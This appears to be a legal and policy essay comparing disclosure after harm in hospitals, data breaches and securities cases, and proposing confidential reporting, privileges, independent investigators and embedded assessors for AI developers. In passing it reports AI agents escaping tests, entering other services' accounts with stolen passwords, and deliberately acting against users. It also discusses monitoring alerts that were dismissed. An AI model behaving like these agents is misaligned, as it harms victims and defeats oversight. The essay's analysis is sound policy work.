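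Apology laws and the Michigan programme probably had different results because the programme gave patients more than an expression of regret. Under a typical apology law, a doctor can safely express regret but not explain what happened. The patient learns that something may have gone wrong and still needs a lawyer to find out what. Michigan patients got an explanation and, if the hospital was at fault, an offer of compensation. They also had more reason to believe the hospital when it denied an error, because it was known to admit others. Their lawyers had less to do, and many plaintiffs' lawyers there began charging by the hour instead of taking a share of the money in cases where the hospital had admitted its mistake.

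McMichael and colleagues conclude that individual doctors should not apologise except as part of a full programme, and many defence lawyers would agree. If the same holds for AI, it is legally unwise for a chief executive to post a heartfelt apology without any findings or an offer to the victims. This supports investigating and offering more at least as much as it supports saying less.

### What happened when other hospitals tried it

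Michigan employs its doctors and insures itself, so one institution could decide to admit fault and pay. At Erlanger, a hospital system in Tennessee, the doctors were not employees and bought their own insurance. Erlanger began a similar programme in 2009. Over 12 years of data, claims fell by 66% and defence costs by 51%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals cut liability costs when staff apologizes for medical errors, study finds*. When staff explained an error to the family, an apology alone resolved 43% of the cases, even though 60% of those patients had lawyers. Van Horn's remark to Newswise that "people sue for money" therefore seems too simple. But the Tennessee study also compared one hospital system with its own past.

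Kachalia, Sands and colleagues (2018) used a better design in *Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals’ Malpractice Claims And Costs*. They compared trends at four Massachusetts hospitals that adopted such a programme with trends at similar hospitals that did not. New claims and defence costs improved at some of the four, but total liability costs did not change significantly at any of them (Medical Xpress, *Study finds hospital communication-and-resolution programs do not expand liability risk*, 2018). The four hospitals saw little of the large savings seen in Michigan, but none did worse.

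A second Massachusetts study followed individual cases. *Outcomes In Two Massachusetts Hospital Systems Give Reason For Optimism* (Mello, Kachalia and colleagues, 2017) found that 5% of the events handled under the programme led to claims or lawsuits. That is about 50 of the 989 events reported in Stanford Health Policy's *In patient injury cases, revealing facts & offering apology*. It's hard to say whether 50 is low without knowing how many of the patients would have claimed without the programme. In 91% of the events, the hospital concluded that it owed no compensation, so the study mostly tested explaining bad outcomes rather than admitting errors.

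In the hospital research, studies with stronger designs find smaller benefits. The review *Patient characteristics of, and remedial interventions for, complaints and medico-legal claims* covers five studies of these programmes. Four reported improvements, the one with a proper comparison group was less favourable, and the reviewers rated the evidence as poor. Hospitals also choose whether to adopt a programme, and those that expected it to go badly presumably chose not to.

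These programmes are also difficult to run properly. *Responding to harm with compassion, accountability, and transparency* (Benjamin and Gallagher, 2026) lists five essential parts: early detection, continuing contact with the family, careful analysis, support for everyone involved, and a proactive offer. Benjamin and Gallagher say that few organisations do all five reliably. Gallagher told UW Medicine that most hospitals with a programme are "flying blind" about how well it works.

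So the hospital evidence doesn't support lawyers who tell clients that openness will save money. It also counts against the warning that admitting errors will ruin a client, because no hospital in these studies saw its costs rise after adopting a full programme.

### Which data breaches end up in court?

Researchers can compare hospitals with their own past, when they disclosed less. But the law usually requires companies to give notice of a data breach, so researchers there can study only what else a company did. For *Empirical Analysis of Data Breach Litigation* (2014), Sasha Romanosky, David Hoffman and Alessandro Acquisti collected the court records of more than 230 federal lawsuits over data breaches between 2000 and 2010, and compared breaches that led to lawsuits with breaches that did not.

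The odds of a lawsuit after a breach were 3.5 times higher when people had lost money. They were one-sixth as high when the company had offered free credit monitoring, which warns people if somebody opens an account in their name. If 5 in 100 breaches would otherwise lead to a lawsuit, dividing the odds by six leaves fewer than 1 in 100. Defendants settled 30% more often when plaintiffs alleged a financial loss.

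The measured effect of offering credit monitoring is strikingly large for something so cheap, and it probably overstates the real effect. Companies that offer it may also write better letters, answer the phone and have better lawyers, any of which could keep them out of court. On the other hand, companies have most reason to offer it after the worst breaches, which would make the real effect larger than the measured one. The lawsuits are also old, and the data leave out state courts.

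The study suggests that victims of an AI incident may be less likely to sue if the developer gives them help that fits their problem. If a developer's agent has entered a company's server, that company needs the agent's logs, a list of stolen passwords and perhaps money for its own investigation. Offering credit monitoring reveals nothing about a breach, but providing these things reveals facts that counsel might prefer to keep private. No comparable help exists for a family whose son has died. Every breach in the study had become public, so the study doesn't show whether a developer should disclose an incident that is still secret.

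### Bad news for shareholders

Securities lawsuits are different because delay directly increases what a company may owe. Suppose managers learn that profits will be poor, and a million shares a week are selling for $10 more than they would if everyone knew. After one week of silence, buyers have overpaid by $10 million. After four weeks, they have overpaid by $40 million and can argue that the managers hid the truth.

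Douglas Skinner made this argument in *Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad News* (1994). He studied 93 companies listed on NASDAQ in the 1980s and found that they gave early warning of about a quarter of their very bad quarterly results, but of less than a tenth of the others. He would expect this pattern if managers feared lawsuits, but it would also make sense if they feared angry analysts and investors. Skinner accepted that as a second motive, and the data can't easily separate the two.

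It is harder to establish whether the early warning helps. Companies with the worst news have the most reason to warn investors and are also the most likely to be sued, so a simple count makes warnings appear to cause lawsuits. In *Does Disclosure Deter or Trigger Litigation?* (2005), Laura Field, Michelle Lowry and Susan Shu addressed this by jointly estimating how the risk of a lawsuit affects disclosure and how disclosure affects that risk. They found no evidence that disclosure triggers lawsuits and some evidence that it deters certain kinds. Their method needs a factor that affects a company's disclosures but doesn't otherwise affect its chance of being sued, and such factors are rare.

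Comparisons between AI developers can mislead in the same way. The Hugging Face attack was serious enough to cause both OpenAI's 38-page report and California's lawsuit against the company, so this example doesn't show that long reports attract lawsuits.

Being sued does seem to change what companies say. *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* (2009), by Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk, examines 827 class actions filed between 1996 and 2005 over companies' disclosures. The companies gave investors less information after they were sued, even though Congress had strengthened the legal protection for forecasts in 1995. Some of the reduction may have other causes, since a sued company has often just had a terrible year, and a new chief executive may dislike forecasts. The study doesn't show whether saying less protected the companies.

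If the fall in disclosure was a response to the lawsuits, executives and their lawyers concluded that disclosure had caused the lawsuits, though Field and colleagues' results suggest it often hadn't. OpenAI's more defensive account after the Raine family sued looks similar, but one company over three months is weak evidence compared with 827 lawsuits.

Of these findings, Skinner's applies least well to private AI developers, which have no public share price to inflate. It applies much better to Anthropic, whose shares have traded publicly since November 2026. Delay can also increase the cost of some AI incidents, such as a theft of passwords that the victim could have changed had they known. It adds much less to the cost of a single completed harm, such as the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

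### Do powerful general counsel mean less disclosure?

A few researchers have studied the general counsel, who heads a company's legal department. They can't observe how much influence a general counsel has, so they use rank or pay as a stand-in.

Byungjin Kwak, Byung Ro and Inho Suk found in *The Composition of Top Management with General Counsel and Voluntary Information Disclosure* (2012) that companies with a general counsel among their top executives issued earnings forecasts more often than other companies. If senior lawyers simply kept companies quiet, we would expect fewer forecasts. Having a lawyer among them may make executives more confident that a forecast is safe to publish. But a company that publishes many forecasts also has more reason to promote its lawyer, and the study can't rule out that this explains the result.

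More disclosure is not necessarily better disclosure. In *Corporate General Counsel and Financial Reporting Quality* (2015), Justin Hopkins, Edward Maydew and Mohan Venkatachalam found lower-quality financial reports and more aggressive accounting at companies with highly paid general counsel, although these lawyers seemed to keep the accounts within the rules. High pay could make a lawyer reluctant to object, or companies that like to push the limits of the rules may pay more for a lawyer who knows those limits.

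Neither study is about accidents. A company can forecast profits without admitting wrongdoing, so a general counsel who is happy to approve a forecast could still cut every sentence about why an agent escaped. But the second result resembles some of the AI developers' statements, which mislead readers even though each sentence is defensible.

### What is different about AI developers

Reputation contributed to the results in Michigan. The same local lawyers brought repeated cases against the hospitals and could learn that a denial was usually honest. An AI developer's agents mostly encounter people who have no such experience with the company and may never deal with it again. A developer with hundreds of incidents could earn a reputation for candour among plaintiffs' lawyers, but it would have to be candid in many cases before that reputation helped.

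A hospital also knows whom it has injured and can usually estimate what the injury is worth. OpenAI was still searching 50 petabytes of data months after the Hugging Face attack, and couldn't have made a sensible offer to people it hadn't identified. It could have told each victim what it knew and promised an offer later. This approach is closer to the Michigan model than an apology alone, but no study has tested it.

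An AI developer's admission can also help more plaintiffs than a hospital's. If a hospital admits that a nurse gave one patient the wrong drug, the admission helps that patient's case and hardly anyone else's. But every family suing over a long ChatGPT conversation could quote OpenAI's statement that the product's safeguards can weaken in long conversations. How much that statement costs OpenAI depends on how many such families there are, which the company may not know.

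OpenAI could easily afford to pay each of the 100 or so organisations it notified the Massachusetts median of $75,000, or about $7.5 million in total, but settling with them wouldn't end California's lawsuit, which the state brought on behalf of the public. None of the hospital studies measured how public enforcers react to an admission, and the record outside medicine is mixed. Federal prosecutors counted the new management's disclosure in Uber's favour when they decided not to charge the company, while California quoted OpenAI's own warnings and reports against it.

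The hardest difference to study is the size of the worst case. A hospital system with hundreds of claims can sensibly focus on the average cost. Suppose an AI developer expects openness to save it $20 million in ordinary claims, but also to raise the chance of a $10 billion judgment by one percentage point. The added risk costs it $100 million on average (1% of $10 billion), so it should keep quiet if money is all it cares about. If openness instead lowers that chance by a point, because it looks better to a jury than concealment, the developer gains $120 million on average. Nobody can learn from twelve years of claims in Michigan whether openness would raise or lower that chance, and the developer's lawyers don't know either.

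## Which legal changes could bring out more facts without excusing the harm?

An AI developer's lawyers can't know whether candour will raise or lower the cost of a lawsuit, so many will advise saying little. Lawmakers can change that advice by barring plaintiffs from using certain reports as evidence, penalising silence, or appointing independent investigators. Most of these changes have drawbacks, often for the victim. A good rule must therefore specify what the developer shares and with whom, which uses of that information are prohibited, and what evidence remains available to the victim.

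### Reports that stay out of court

Three American schemes protect people or companies that report failures.

| Scheme | Who tells whom | Main protection | What victims keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) | Pilots, air traffic controllers and others tell NASA, which removes names before sharing reports | The aviation regulator can't use a report to punish the person who filed it | Evidence about accidents, which the system excludes |
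| Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act (2005) | Hospitals send analyses of errors to specialised safety organisations | Courts can't use the analyses in most cases | Medical records and other ordinary records |
| Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA, 2022) | Companies in sectors such as energy and finance tell the Department of Homeland Security | Plaintiffs can't obtain the report or use it in court | Records the company did not make solely for the report |

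The aviation system dates from 1976. A pilot who reports an accidental rule violation within 10 days normally avoids a fine or suspension, even if the regulator learns of it from someone else. The protection doesn't cover crimes or deliberate violations. Because NASA receives the reports, a pilot doesn't have to confess to the agency that issued her licence.

An engineer at an AI company who mistakenly left a test network open has no licence to lose. She is more likely to fear her employer, and a regulator's promise not to punish her would do little to ease that fear. Removing names from reports also protects people less in an industry with a handful of large developers. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which examines reporting in nine safety-critical industries, treats who receives reports and whether reporters are anonymous as separate questions.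 Lawmakers could therefore copy NASA's role in receiving reports without relying on anonymity.

The strongest complaint against the hospital law is that it hides the most useful document from the injured patient. Hospitals also have a reason to label as much as possible as protected analysis. The law addresses this by leaving the patient's medical record outside the privilege. After an AI incident, the agent's transcripts and the monitoring alerts should also be outside the privilege, whatever the developer later does with copies.

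According to Schwarcz and colleagues, a CIRCIA report must include, where applicable, the weaknesses the attackers exploited, the defences in place and the estimated dates. California's AI law requires much less. But Schwarcz and colleagues doubt that CIRCIA will solve the wider problem, because it does nothing to get facts to insurers or business partners and relies on companies to document their incidents properly.

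### What a safe harbour is worth

A safe harbour is a rule that limits the legal use of reported information if the company meets set conditions. The earlier invented example, with $40 million in liability and another $10 million for concealment, shows how one might work. Without one, staying silent was cheaper for the company unless the facts had more than an 80% chance of coming out.

Suppose the developer can now report in confidence, and writing the report and making repairs costs $2 million. If the facts emerge anyway, it still owes $40 million but avoids the extra $10 million for hiding the incident from the authorities. If *p* is the chance that the facts emerge, the expected cost in millions of dollars is 2 + 40*p* for reporting and 50*p* for silence. Reporting is cheaper when *p* is above 20%.

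That is a big improvement for the regulator, but the developer saves money mainly because the victims may never find out, so confidentiality alone is a poor way to get facts to them. If the law also makes the developer notify victims, and they all claim in full, reporting is certain to cost $42 million. Silence is then cheaper again unless *p* is above 42/50, or 84%. The real threshold would be lower because many victims never claim. A penalty that raised the cost of concealment from $10 million to $60 million would cut the 84% threshold to 42%.

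A developer could also abuse the protection by reporting ten harmless escapes and leaving out an eleventh that did damage. Lawmakers can respond by protecting only prompt and complete reports. Completeness is harder to check than promptness because honest first reports usually leave things out. OpenAI didn't disclose that its agents had entered accounts on other services until a week after its first statement about Hugging Face. A workable condition would hold each report to what a diligent investigation could have found at the time, much as the consumer-product rules do, and would require updates.

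### Protecting the analysis and releasing the evidence

Some American judges have recognised a privilege for self-critical analysis, which protects a company's frank review of its own failures whether or not a lawyer took part. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a federal court in Washington, D.C. protected the minutes of hospital staff meetings, reasoning that doctors would not criticise each other's work if plaintiffs could read what they said. Many other judges have refused to recognise the privilege. The Ninth Circuit declined to protect a cruise company's routine safety reviews in *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), partly because avoiding lawsuits over unsafe conditions already gives companies a good reason to carry out such reviews. Because counsel can't promise that the privilege will apply, it probably does little to make engineers more candid.

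Schwarcz and colleagues would replace this uncertainty with a statute. Earlier proposals by the law professor Jeff Kosseff and the Sedona Conference, a legal research group, would have protected security work done before and after a breach. Schwarcz and colleagues would exclude the work done before. Almost all their interviewees said confidentiality worries had little effect on that work, so protecting it would bring little benefit and would hide whether a company had been careful.

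The proposed privilege would start with the breach. It would cover the company's own technical staff even if no lawyer was involved, and the company would not lose it by sharing material with insurers, regulators or business partners. The proposal would also add an evidence rule modelled on Rule 407, the rule on later repairs. The privilege would protect a report's recommendations even if the company never carried them out, while the evidence rule would cover plain facts, such as the company's decision to require stronger passwords a week later.

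In return, companies would have to preserve server logs, disk images and other files, through a process separate from their own incident response, and hand them to plaintiffs in discovery. In another version of the proposal, automated tools would turn the data into a report, because plaintiffs' lawyers and regulators may not be able to interpret the raw data themselves.

The evidence preserved after an AI incident should include the model, because without it nobody can test whether it would do the same thing again. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not run the prototype mainly responsible, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. Keeping a dangerous model risks its theft, so a court would have to let experts test it on the developer's premises.

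The proposal's starting point is harder to apply to AI developers. A developer that has just had an escape is usually still testing similar models, and the same test can be both a response to that escape and a precaution against another. Its lawyers would have a strong incentive to call all such work incident response. A time limit, or a requirement to tie each protected document to a named incident, would help prevent this.

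### Investigators with their own powers

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates aviation accidents, can demand records and question witnesses but can't fine anyone. Federal law bars its reports on probable cause from damages suits. Its investigators' factual reports can still be used, so a passenger's lawyer can rely on the recorded airspeed and the maintenance history but needs another expert to prove the cause. Manufacturers and airlines take part in its investigations because they know the aircraft best, but the NTSB doesn't let them send lawyers as their representatives.

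On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's first statement, METR published its own proposal for investigating AI incidents. It had already documented 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants developers to log such incidents and investigate the worst, with independent researchers leading the work or reviewing it in depth. The researchers would run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They might also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes.

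METR mostly asks about the model, including whether it tried to deceive people, whether training rewarded the behaviour and whether the planned repairs would fix the cause. The NTSB also examines how an operator supervised its staff. An AI investigator with a similar remit would ask who dismissed an alert and why the tests continued. The answers would matter more to a negligence claim, and a developer's lawyers would resist these questions most.

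METR accepts that a full investigation of this kind could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower reports first. Publishing the findings can also expose an unfixed flaw, but an investigator could give the victim the technical details at once and withhold them from the public until it is repaired. Compulsory investigations might also lead developers to keep fewer records, which is harder to address. Lawmakers would probably have to specify which logs a developer must keep, as aviation regulators do with flight recorders.

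### Assessors who come by invitation

No law has given METR such powers over AI developers, but two companies have since given outside assessors access by contract. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work with "employee-like access". Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish.

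OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce a month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce describes its terms in detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
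|---|---|---|---|
| Team and period | Six people, from October | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | "Employee-like" | Selected models, training data and researchers | A handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected tests |
| What the developer can redact | Any non-public information, in METR's November reports | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
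| What the assessor can't publish | No veto | What staff say, unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo confirms it independently | Results about internal-only models |

All three can tell readers when redactions affected their conclusions. Under OpenAI's other two agreements, METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within it, while Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers.

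In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published under Anthropic's terms, METR reported that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR still published criticism the same day in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), where it agreed that catastrophic risk from the models had been low but thought it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

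Readers of those reports learn what METR thinks but can't check most of its reasons. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, objects to relying on opaque judgement of this kind. She argues that the science of losing control of AI is too young for outsiders to "verify" safety claims as an auditor would. If she is right, two competent assessors could disagree about the same redacted evidence, and the public would have no way to choose between them.

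OpenAI's terms raise a different problem. An assessor working under Transluce's agreement could not have published its results about the main model in the Hugging Face attack, because that model was an internal prototype. The complete findings do go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so directors would at least find it harder to claim later that nobody had told them, as General Motors' general counsel was able to do.

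Delaying publication can also work as a partial veto. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's September principles for assessors include time to fix findings before publication. Such a delay is sensible for an unrepaired flaw if it has a fixed end. METR did an assessment at Anthropic in October and published it on 5 November.

Critics have focused on OpenAI's limits on assessors talking to staff. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak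 to more people.

Lawyers may have helped shape both limits. Slack channels mix legal advice with engineering discussion, and showing them to an outsider could waive privilege over the advice. A plaintiff could use a company's formal attestation as an admission, so counsel very probably reviews each one. Concerns about trade secrets and security could also explain the limits, and no public record shows who proposed them. A contract between OpenAI and an assessor also doesn't bind a court, which could still order either of them to produce the unredacted findings.

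### Protecting employees who report

An assessor who relies on approved interviews may never meet the engineer who saw the first alert. NPR reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. A worried engineer would therefore have little reason to contact Apollo.

Whistleblower laws offer her another route, but it is narrow. California's AI law protects certain safety staff, but outside assessors are not among the people it protects them for reporting to. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who reveal trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime or other violation of law, but an escape may not clearly be one. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud, so it has covered Anthropic's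 staff since the company listed its shares, but it probably doesn't cover OpenAI's.

Lawmakers could close much of this gap by protecting reports of serious danger whether or not anyone broke the law, and by adding approved investigators to the list of people who can receive those reports. The dispute over whether OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak for talking to METR shows why the second change matters. A clear rule would establish which conversations OpenAI could punish, though it would not resolve the disagreement about the facts.

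Employers can fairly object that staff may misread an incident, reveal an unfixed flaw or pass on privileged advice. These are good reasons for sending the first report to an official or investigator who can check it and must keep it confidential, but weaker reasons for requiring employees to tell their employer first.

### One break-in under three regimes

Suppose a developer's test agent uses a stolen password to enter a payroll company's server on a Friday night and copies 40 files of software designs. An engineer had switched off a network filter to save time, and a colleague had dismissed an alert about the same agent that Wednesday. The files contain no personal data, nobody is hurt, and the payroll company has not noticed.

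| | No protection | Confidential reporting | Independent investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll company | A brief notice, or nothing | The same, unless the law requires more | A list of the copied files within days, and a factual report within weeks |
| Regulator | Nothing, unless a reporting law applies | The filter and the dismissed alert, within days | The same facts, then a finding on the cause |
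| Public | A short statement, or nothing | One more incident in an annual total | The factual report, without unfixed flaws, then the cause |

Without protection, counsel would hire a security firm and limit what the firm writes down. The payroll company could get the transcripts and the alert through discovery, but only if it learned of the break-in and sued.

Confidential reporting helps other developers most. The regulator could warn them about the filter within a week, without naming anyone. If the payroll company sued, it could not use the report, but it could still demand the original alert and question the engineer who dismissed it under oath. The company can sue only if it knows about the incident, so the law should separately require the developer to tell it which files the agent copied.

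An independent investigation would give the payroll company the facts without a lawsuit. If the company did sue, its lawyer could show a jury that the alert came two days before the break-in. But if the investigators concluded that the developer had no clear rule about who answers alerts, an NTSB-style law would keep that conclusion out of the trial, and the payroll company would have to pay an expert to reach it again. This would burden the victim, but it would let the developer's staff discuss the cause with investigators without the investigators' conclusions being used against the developer at trial.

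Few incidents would get this kind of investigation. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of computing, so 80 similar ones would cost $32 million. OpenAI could afford that, but there may not be enough independent people who know how to do the work. An agency that receives all the confidential reports should choose the cases, because a developer making the choice could call the payroll break-in a minor test result.
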